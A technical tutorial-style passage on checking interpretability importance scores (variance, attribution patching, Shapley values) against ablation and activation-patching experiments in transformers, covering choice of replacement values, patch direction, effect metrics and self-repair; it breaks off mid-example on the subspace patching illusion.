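# Validating component importance scores against causal interventions

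## What an importance score claims and what an intervention measures

In interpretability research, an importance score represents how much one part of a neural network matters to something the network does. Researchers use these scores to decide which attention heads, neurons or learned features to study, and sometimes cite them as evidence for a claim about how a model works. They can test whether a part matters directly by intervening on it, which means changing it while the model runs and looking at the output. Testing every part this way requires a separate run for each part on every input, which is too much computation for a large model. Many rankings therefore use measures that are faster to compute, such as how much a part's activity varies or the slope of the output with respect to that activity. Calling a part important because of such a measure amounts to predicting that intervening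 on it would affect the output, and researchers can check that prediction on a sample of parts.

Checking importance scores against interventions is part of a longer process. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering a network as splitting it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. They complain that researchers in the field have often presented untested hypotheses as conclusions.

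### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test model for this work, the vector has 768 entries. Each of the model's 12 layers adds to it twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the rest, the more probable that token is as the next token.

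Attention heads are the parts that move information between token positions. A head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted mix of information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP neuron works at a single position and is simpler. In the notation of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, neuron *j* has the activation

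$$a_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where *x* is the normalised residual stream, the weights and the bias *b* come from training, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. That one number then scales a fixed output vector, which goes into the residual stream.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use for explaining what a network does. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an extra network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In this report, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, a neuron or an SAE feature.

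### Measuring an effect

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works with a pair of prompts that differ in one name:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to"

The right continuation is "Mary" for the upper sentence and "John" for the lower one. To study how a model finds the right name, we need a single number that measures how well it does so, called the effect metric *M*. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type and measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name.

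In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. A component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change it. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a given contribution counts for about the same regardless of what else is in the stream. Probabilities lack that property. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

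Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or the activation's average over many inputs. The choice of value affects the result. If *M* drops, the model was relying on something in that activation.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on a contrasting prompt, then recomputes the later layers. The change in *M* shows whether the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

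Both come down to the same subtraction. Write *a* for the component's original activation and *a* + δ for the new one. The effect, in the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

with everything else about the input held fixed. In patching, δ is the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. In ablation it is the distance from the original activation to the uninformative value. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the upper sentence, and falls to 1.8 when a researcher patches in one head's activation from the lower sentence. Then Δ = −1.2, and the minus sign means that the head had been helping the right answer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, average Δ over many prompt pairs and then drop the sign, since they want to know only how much a component matters.

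An effect defined this way depends on the prompt pair and the metric. If a head only signals that a name should come next, it does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing and Δ is zero, even though the model might not produce a name at all without it. A component therefore has no general "true importance" for a score to match, only the effect of a stated intervention on a stated metric over a stated set of prompts.

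### Three families of score

**Activation statistics** describe how a component behaves over a set of inputs, without reference to the output. The usual example is variance:

$$s_i = \mathrm{Var}_x[a_i(x)]$$

Other scores computed from activations include the average size of the activation and the share of inputs on which it is above zero. Suppose *M* depended linearly on the activation of component *i*, with slope $g_i$. Replacing the activation with its mean $\mu_i$ would then change *M* on prompt *x* by $g_i(\mu_i - a_i(x))$, and the average squared change over all prompts would be $g_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}[a_i]$. Variance would therefore rank components in the same order as mean ablation only if the slope had about the same size for every component. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses importance as variance × sensitivity, and a variance score gives only the first factor. Even with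 equal slopes, only the order would match, because variance is not in units of logits. The variance formula also doesn't include *M*, so a neuron gets the same score on a given set of prompts whether *M* measures performance on names or on verb agreement.

**Gradient scores** supply the missing slope. The main one is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced as a fast stand-in for activation patching:

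$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which *M* changes as the activation starts to move away from *a*, and the estimate multiplies that rate by the whole step δ. Unlike variance, the result estimates Δ itself, in the same units and with a sign. It equals Δ if *M* keeps changing at the same rate all the way from *a* to *a* + δ, but it can be wrong if the rate changes. For example, if *M* = *a*² and the patch moves *a* from 1 to 0, the true effect is −1. The gradient at 1 is 2 and δ is −1, so the estimate is −2, twice the true effect. The later layers of a transformer contain many such nonlinearities, and how much they curve over the length of the patch is an open question for any real component.

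**Shapley-style scores** average over many ablations. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the filters of image-recognition networks, and *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied it to attention heads by giving each head an on/off switch. The score is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[V(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi)\right]$$

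Here π is a random order in which to switch the components on, $S_\pi$ is the set of components before *i* in that order, and *V* is the network's performance with only the listed components intact. An ordinary ablation covers only one of these cases, the removal of *i* from the otherwise complete network. The score and the ablation effect agree (apart from the sign) if *i* adds the same amount whichever other components are present.

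Redundancy breaks that condition. If either of two heads is enough to produce a logit difference of 3, and the difference is 0 with neither, then ablating one head alone has zero effect. Each head's Shapley value is 1.5, the average of the 3 it adds when it comes first in the order and the 0 it adds when it comes last. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. Both numbers in the example are reasonable, since zero correctly predicts the effect of removing one head and 1.5 is a fair share of the credit for the behaviour.

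### What a full sweep costs

Each intervention needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to logits). GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 36,864 MLP neurons (3,072 per layer). In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts MLP outputs) with 589,824 learned features on the same model. The table shows what it would take to patch every component once on 100 prompts.

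| Components of GPT-2 small | Number | Forward passes for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 14,400 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 3,686,400 |
| Transcoder features | 589,824 | 58,982,400 |

(The last row is an upper limit. Most features are off on any given prompt, and there is no point in patching a feature that is off on both.)

Attribution patching gets estimates for all the heads and neurons from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. The forward passes record the activations on the two prompts. The backward pass, the same procedure used in training, computes the slope of *M* with respect to every activation, and the estimates then require only multiplication. For 100 pairs, that makes 200 forward and 100 backward passes. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 400 forward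 passes, roughly 9,000 times fewer than the neuron sweep.

GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and a researcher with a good GPU and some time could run the 3.7 million passes. This quickly becomes impractical for larger models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations on one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate target. Patching them all at a thousand forward passes a second would take a month.

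Activation statistics need the least compute of all, at one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass. Shapley values need far more. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) puts the exact calculation for *N* heads at 2^*N* evaluations, which is about 2 × 10^43 for 144 heads, so in practice researchers sample. Even 100 random orders take 1.44 million forward passes for the heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts, a hundred times as many as patching each head once. The reason to compute a plain Shapley average instead of running a sweep of single ablations is that it accounts for how components interact.

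### Three uses of a score

How accurate a score must be depends on its use. The least demanding use is shortlisting. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching components one at a time, in descending order of attribution score, so that the score is used only to choose where to look. Patching a shortlist of 500 GPT-2 small neurons on 100 prompts takes 50,000 forward passes, about 1.4% of the full sweep. If 400 of the 500 do nothing, the researcher has wasted some compute but drawn no false conclusion. A neuron that matters but scores near zero is a worse problem, because nobody patches it. Nanda likewise argues that when attribution patching is used to generate hypotheses, false negatives matter far more than false positives or errors in size.

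Pruning the least important tenth of a model's heads, or keeping the top 20, depends on the order of their scores. Doubling every score preserves that order, but errors that differ between components can change it. Adding the same error to every score preserves the signed order but can change a ranking by absolute size. For example, if two heads have true effects of 1.0 and −1.2 and every estimate is 0.5 too high, the estimates are 1.5 and −0.7. The first head then ranks above the second by absolute size, although its true effect is smaller in magnitude.

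The most demanding use of a score is as evidence. If a researcher writes that one head accounts for a third of the logit difference, or that a model's refusals do not depend on some feature, the number has to be right, including its sign, and false positives matter as much as false negatives. Zhang and Wang warn that such scores often support claims about circuits, the sets of components that carry out a behaviour, so a systematic error in the scores can produce a wrong account of the mechanism. This matters more if the account goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Correcting scores also takes more knowledge than choosing which ones to verify. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show that knowing how large each error is likely to be is enough to choose, but correcting an estimate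 also requires knowing the error's direction.

Single-component scores, however accurate, also cannot establish that a group of components together accounts for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which intervenes on components one at a time to find hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which intervenes on many at once to test whether a proposed circuit covers the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' explanation of the name task involves 26 attention heads working together. Correctly measuring each head's individual effect would not have been enough to support this explanation, because individual effects need not add up to the joint effect. In the example of the two redundant heads, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the whole logit difference.

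## Choosing the reference intervention

A component's effect is defined only for a stated intervention, so a score can be right or wrong only relative to a reference intervention. This is the ablation or patch whose measured effects a researcher compares with the score. Researchers have many interventions to choose from. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks an ablation method into six separate choices, which earlier work on circuits had combined in many different ways.

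### Four kinds of ablation

Let *a*(*x*) be the component's normal activation on prompt *x*, and *v* the value that replaces it. The common ablations differ only in *v*:

- Zero ablation: $v = 0$
- Mean ablation: $v = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')]$
- Resample ablation: $v = a(x')$, for another prompt *x'* drawn at random
- Optimal ablation: $v = a^* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(f(x, v), f(x))\right]$

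In the last formula, *f*(*x*) is the full model's output, *f*(*x*, *v*) is its output with the activation set to *v*, and the loss *L* measures how far apart the two are.

Zero ablation measures the effect of turning the component off entirely, as pruning would. Mean ablation keeps the component's typical output and tests whether the variation around it matters. Resample ablation tests whether the activation has to come from this prompt or could come from any other. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform with the best possible constant in the component's place.

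For every kind of ablation except zero ablation, the measured effect also depends on which prompts supply the replacement values. A mean over name-task prompts still contains whatever those prompts have in common, such as a signal that a name comes next, while a mean over general text mostly doesn't.

### A component that hardly varies

Suppose component A has a mean output of about 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and later layers depend on that nearly constant value. Component B has a mean output of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The logit difference changes by 0.4 per unit of either component's output.

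| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Typical effect of mean ablation (logits) | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Typical effect of zero ablation (logits) | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Variance and mean ablation both rank B far above A, while zero ablation reverses the order. As the previous section showed, variance must give the same order as mean ablation when the slopes are equal. Zero ablation can give a different order because its average squared effect is $g^2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, where *g* is the slope, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation, and variance has no μ² term. Both interventions give correct answers here, because replacing A with a fixed 5 loses almost nothing, while deleting it without a replacement loses 2 logits.

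Some vision models process a few extra learned tokens, called registers, alongside the pieces of the image. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) set the registers of the image model DINOv3 to zero, and classification accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 62% when they instead replaced the registers with their average values, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. Mean replacement can still do damage, since applying it to the token that summarises the whole image reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level. Accuracy apparently depends on having something register-like in the register positions but, on the tasks they tested, not on the values specific to each image.

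The μ² term also suggests that the choice between zero and mean ablation will matter more when mean activations are far from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. In five of the models, mean activations were very close to zero, and the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2 XL, where the means are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The means are quick to check before choosing between the two.

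Zero and mean ablation often agree when applied to whole groups of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits of heads and MLP blocks from five models, and the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they found the circuit. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar match for the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most to a set of school maths problems. Zero ablation of these heads lowered performance by 40.6, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3.

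For single heads, the choice of reference can change the conclusion. A hobbyist trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and found a feature that responds when a word occurs for the second time. The experimenter then ablated the layer's heads one by one to find which one drives the feature. Under zero ablation, head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, versus 19% or less for the other heads in the comparison. Under mean ablation, the same head raised it by 7%, and no head changed it by more than about 14%. The claim that head 3 drives this feature therefore holds only under zero ablation. The experiment covered one feature in one layer and didn't include resampling. Backup heads, a form of self-repair, could also have hidden a real contribution from head 3 under mean ablation.

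### The least harmful replacement

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values directly. They ablated random selections of attention neurons (single entries of a head's output) in four transformers, and added a method of their own, peak ablation, which uses each neuron's most common value. With half the neurons ablated, the share of next tokens that Mistral 7B predicted correctly fell from 60.1% to the following:

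| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Peak | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Activations from random inputs | 17.9–27.0% |

The three constants did about equally well in a vision transformer. In RoBERTa, replacing 90% of the neurons with zero left 11.2% accuracy, while replacing them with the peak left only 6.4%, so no constant is best in every model. The constants are usually close together because most of these neurons centre on zero. Resampling usually does by far the most harm, but the resampled activations here came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which are much rougher substitutes than a matched prompt.

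Replacing a component's activation with another one that the model itself produced can do more damage than replacing it with zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects that help explain this. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the component carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the harm from false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures how much the model relied on the component.

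Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. This minimises spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers false information about the prompt. Any replacement chosen independently of the prompt deletes everything the component conveyed about it, so if two such replacements do different amounts of damage, the difference must come from spoofing, and the less damaging one spoofs less. Li and Janson prove that no random replacement can beat the best constant, since its expected loss is an average over constants and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. In practice, they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, so optimal ablation requires some training for each component.

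Li and Janson found that, on the name task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resample ablation and 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation. They argue that most of what the standard methods measured was spoofing. The choice of ablation also changed how components ranked. The rank correlation with patching from prompts with different names was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

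They tested circuits by ablating everything outside them. For circuits with 1,000 connections, the best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under patching from contrasting prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They also used optimal ablation to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The usual method adds random noise to the subject of a sentence (say "Eiffel Tower"), then restores parts of the model and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back. Replacing the subject with an optimal constant instead located the fact more precisely. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 42.6% of the probability, compared with 20.2% after noise, while the average for a stretch of middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

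However, the low loss is partly a result of the method, because optimal ablation chooses its constants to make the loss low. A constant fitted to the name task carries no information about the individual prompt, but it can still supply whatever all the prompts share. A component that only signals that a name comes next would therefore look unimportant.

Optimal ablation also doesn't come out ahead under every test. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) judge circuits by patching in activations from contrasting prompts and measuring the distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. For GPT-2 small on the name task, attribution patching found circuits that scored 0.03 when it used contrasting-prompt values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. They expected this because the winning method resembled the test. Similarly,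 an importance score built around one kind of replacement can have an advantage when the reference intervention uses the same kind.

### The contrasting prompt

The difference between the two prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that deal with the language.

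Small changes to the contrast can affect which components are found. The circuit for the name task contains three main "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found only one of the three when they changed just the second mention of the repeated name, as in the John and Mary pair above. When they instead corrupted the names in the opening clause, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. They recommend trying several choices of token. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, also uses two contrasts, one that changes the letter of the right option and one that changes its content.

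Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow contrasts for exploring, since these show what each component tracks. To confirm a whole circuit, they advise using prompts that vary everything the circuit is thought to handle.

Instead of using a second prompt, some researchers add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar token. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as the swap did, and on the name task the two methods identified different heads. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap they behave the same way with the names exchanged, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference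 in the swapped prompts but only about half in the noisy ones. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the swap wherever a suitable token exists.

Heimersheim and Nanda go further and prefer patching to ablation in most situations. More recent results from Guo, Du and Chen (2026) support running both. *Beyond Importance* compares swapping and zeroing the same component at the last token of a factual prompt. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP ranks 1st of 24 attention and MLP blocks by the effect of swapping, but 9th by the effect of zeroing. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", inserting that MLP's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer from 1st to 95th place. For this component, wrong content does more harm than no content. This is spoofing again, though Guo and colleagues treat it as a sign of what the component carries.

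The paper supports this reading by controlling what the two prompts share. When both prompts expressed the same relation (such as "is a citizen of"), the swap effect at the first MLP fell from 0.214 to 0.081 on a variance-based scale. When they shared a subject instead, it fell only to 0.172. The MLP therefore seems to carry mainly the relation, so a large swap effect is informative if the researcher knows what differed between the prompts.

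### The direction of the patch

A patch can run in either direction. *Corrupting* (also called noising) copies a component's activations from the contrasting prompt into a run on the original prompt, and tests whether the behaviour depends on that component. *Restoring* (denoising) copies the component's original activations into a run on the contrasting prompt, and tests whether they are enough to bring the behaviour back.

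Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why corrupting and restoring heads can give different results. If a behaviour requires two heads together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring either one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either head is enough on its own, as with the redundant pair earlier, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one fully recovers the behaviour. A check that only corrupts heads or only restores them will miss one of these kinds of head.

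Restoring can also make a late component seem responsible for what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head passes the word "Nobel" to a neuron in the next layer. Restoring the neuron's output alone recovers the answer, because that output already includes the head's contribution. Corrupting the head shows that the behaviour depends on it too.

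Gradient scores also depend on the direction of the patch. In the earlier example of *M* = *a*², the estimate for a patch from 1 to 0 was twice the true effect. The reverse patch, from 0 to 1, changes *M* by +1, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 0 is zero. A fair check therefore has to patch into the same run the gradient came from.

Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring and left the comparison with corrupting to later work. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches in both directions and reports recovery and disruption separately. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) is for studying models that score other models' answers. It corrupts by default, offers restoring as an option, and suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair exists.

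### The effect metric

Besides being nonlinear, probability cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads for the name task. After Zhang and Nanda's token swap, the probability of the original right name averaged 0.03, so no restoring patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for these heads meant an effect below about −0.027. One of the two scored −0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

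The logit difference can also mislead. A model running on the contrasting prompt usually favours the wrong answer strongly. A patch that only damages the model will make it less sure of that answer, which raises the logit difference and looks like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They also warn against using accuracy for exploratory work, since a component can contribute without changing the model's top answer. Log-probability is continuous but saturates once the right answer is the top guess. For questions about the model's whole output rather than one answer, they recommend KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Metrics need very little computation compared with the forward pass, so it makes sense to record several.

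### Matching the intervention to the claim

| Claim about a component | Reference intervention | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model can run with nothing in its place | Zero ablation | Whether a constant would have prevented the damage |
| Its variation across these prompts matters | Mean ablation over the same prompts | Reliance on its average output |
| Its activation has to come from this prompt | Resample ablation | How much of the damage is spoofing |
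| It carries information that no constant can replace | Optimal ablation | Anything the task's prompts have in common |
| It carries one particular fact, such as which name is repeated | Patching between prompts that differ only in that fact | Components that treat both prompts alike |
| The behaviour needs it | Corrupting patch | Redundant components |
| Its original activation is enough to bring the behaviour back | Restoring patch | Components that work only in combination |
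| It works against the right answer | Patching, with the signed change in logit difference and in each logit | Effects on answers outside the chosen pair |
| It does not matter to the behaviour | Mean ablation, plus patching in both directions with several contrasts | Contributions that self-repair hides |

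## Checking whether the intervention itself misleads

A score can be right even when it disagrees with the reference intervention. Ablating a head that matters may barely change the output, because later components make up for the loss. A patch can also change the output by putting the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, which makes a component look important when the model doesn't rely on it.

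### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of changing a component. An ordinary ablation measures the *total effect*, which is the change in the output once every later component has reacted. The *direct effect* is the change when all other components keep their original values.

Estimating the direct effect takes no extra run. The final residual stream is the sum of everything that the components have written at the last token. The model divides this vector by a number σ that is proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation, and then reads off the logits. With σ fixed at its original value, component *i* contributes

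$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{c_i \cdot w}{\sigma}$$

where $c_i$ is the component's output and *w* is the vector that the model uses to read off the answer's logit.

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 logits to the right answer. When a researcher removes it, later heads add 1.4 logits more than before, so the measured total effect is a drop of 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 logits. Compared with that drop, a score of 2.0 would look more than three times too high, even though it equals the head's direct contribution.

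This compensation is called self-repair, and it can happen in two ways. In *backup*, a later head contributes nothing while the original head is active, but adds 1.4 logits when the original is ablated. In *erasure*, a later component subtracts 1.4 logits whenever the original head adds 2.0, and stops when that head is ablated. The direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is 0.6 in both cases. Under backup, the original head supplies 2.0 logits in normal use, so ablation understates its contribution. The direct effect overstates that contribution under erasure, because the later component cancels all but 0.6 logits before the output.

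### How much models repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small on the name task, backup heads began copying the right name to the output. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network.

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and MLP layer, they compared the layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the effect of resample ablation, which replaced the layer's activations with those from 15 other prompts. They expected ablation to have the larger effect, since it should also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. But ablation had the smaller effect for most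 prompts and layers, and the two measures correlated poorly except in late layers.

In the middle layers, the later components restored about 70% of the lost logits, as in the example above. Part of this came from a later attention layer taking over, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs that normally push down the top answer but now did so less. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation.

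Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads rather than whole layers on ordinary training text and still found self-repair in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation. If ablating a head makes the residual stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, which increases all the remaining contributions. With *S* and *S'* for the scale before and after ablation, and no other component reacting, the change is

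$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

If a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio *S*/*S'* is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. In one head they examined closely, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation and on all tokens under zero ablation. They suggest either freezing the normalisation scale or avoiding zero ablation.

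Backup heads may not be spares. On general text, they sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names in the name task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that backup heads can do the same job as the name movers, but the name movers have usually done it first.

### Newer measurements

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on the name task in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, choosing how much to remove so that each model lost roughly the same direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main responding heads at their original outputs. All values below are in logits:

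| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, an ordinary ablation would make the retrieval heads look useless or even slightly harmful. Holding fixed the heads that respond to the ablation recovers most of the missing effect. But this also disturbs the components after those heads, so it does not give a clean estimate of the direct effect. In the 2.8B model, the disturbance makes the measured effect twice the direct contribution.

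The larger models repaired less. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of this to copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model had less suppression to release. If the trend continues, ablation will be more reliable in large models, but 12 billion parameters is still small and the evidence covers only one task.

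Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly the release of opposition that was there all along. They studied true-or-false questions in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict, and varied the signal in those neurons gradually instead of deleting it. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for its normal value and −1 for its value on the opposite statement, the contribution of a later component *r* was close to a straight line:

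$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more as the signal gets weaker. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at strengths between them, with a median error of 9% of the response range. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have produced a flat response and then a jump. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

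They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures measure different things, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does.

Components also commonly oppose each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer opposed that output less and in some cases reinforced it. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, which was used in much of the early work on self-repair, so results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

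### Replacement values outside the normal range

Spoofing, the harm done by false information in a replacement value, can distort even the ablation of a single neuron, as Ahmad and colleagues show. They convert any replacement value *v* to a signal strength:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

Here *a*(*x*) and *a*(*x'*) are the neuron's activations on the current prompt and its opposite, and *m* is their midpoint. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, favours neither verdict. Zero ablation gives λ = −2 on the true statement and λ = 2 on the false one. In both cases, an ablation meant to remove the neuron's signal instead makes it signal "false" twice as strongly as it does on a real false statement.

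Mean ablation avoids this on average, but not for every pair of prompts. If the two activations are 2.9 and 3.1 and the mean over the dataset is 2, the strength is again far outside the normal range of −1 to 1. Resample ablation can also produce a strength far outside this range, depending on which prompt supplies the value.

### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers often want to patch less than a whole component, such as the single direction in an MLP's activations that might encode which name came first. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector *v* changes the activation only in that direction:

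$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along *v* can change the output even if the model doesn't use *v*. This happens when *v* combines two other directions. One is *causally disconnected*, meaning it differs between the prompts but later layers don't use it. The other is *dormant*, meaning it could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output.

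Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. So *h*₁ is disconnected, *h*₂ is dormant, and *h*₃ carries the signal. Now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

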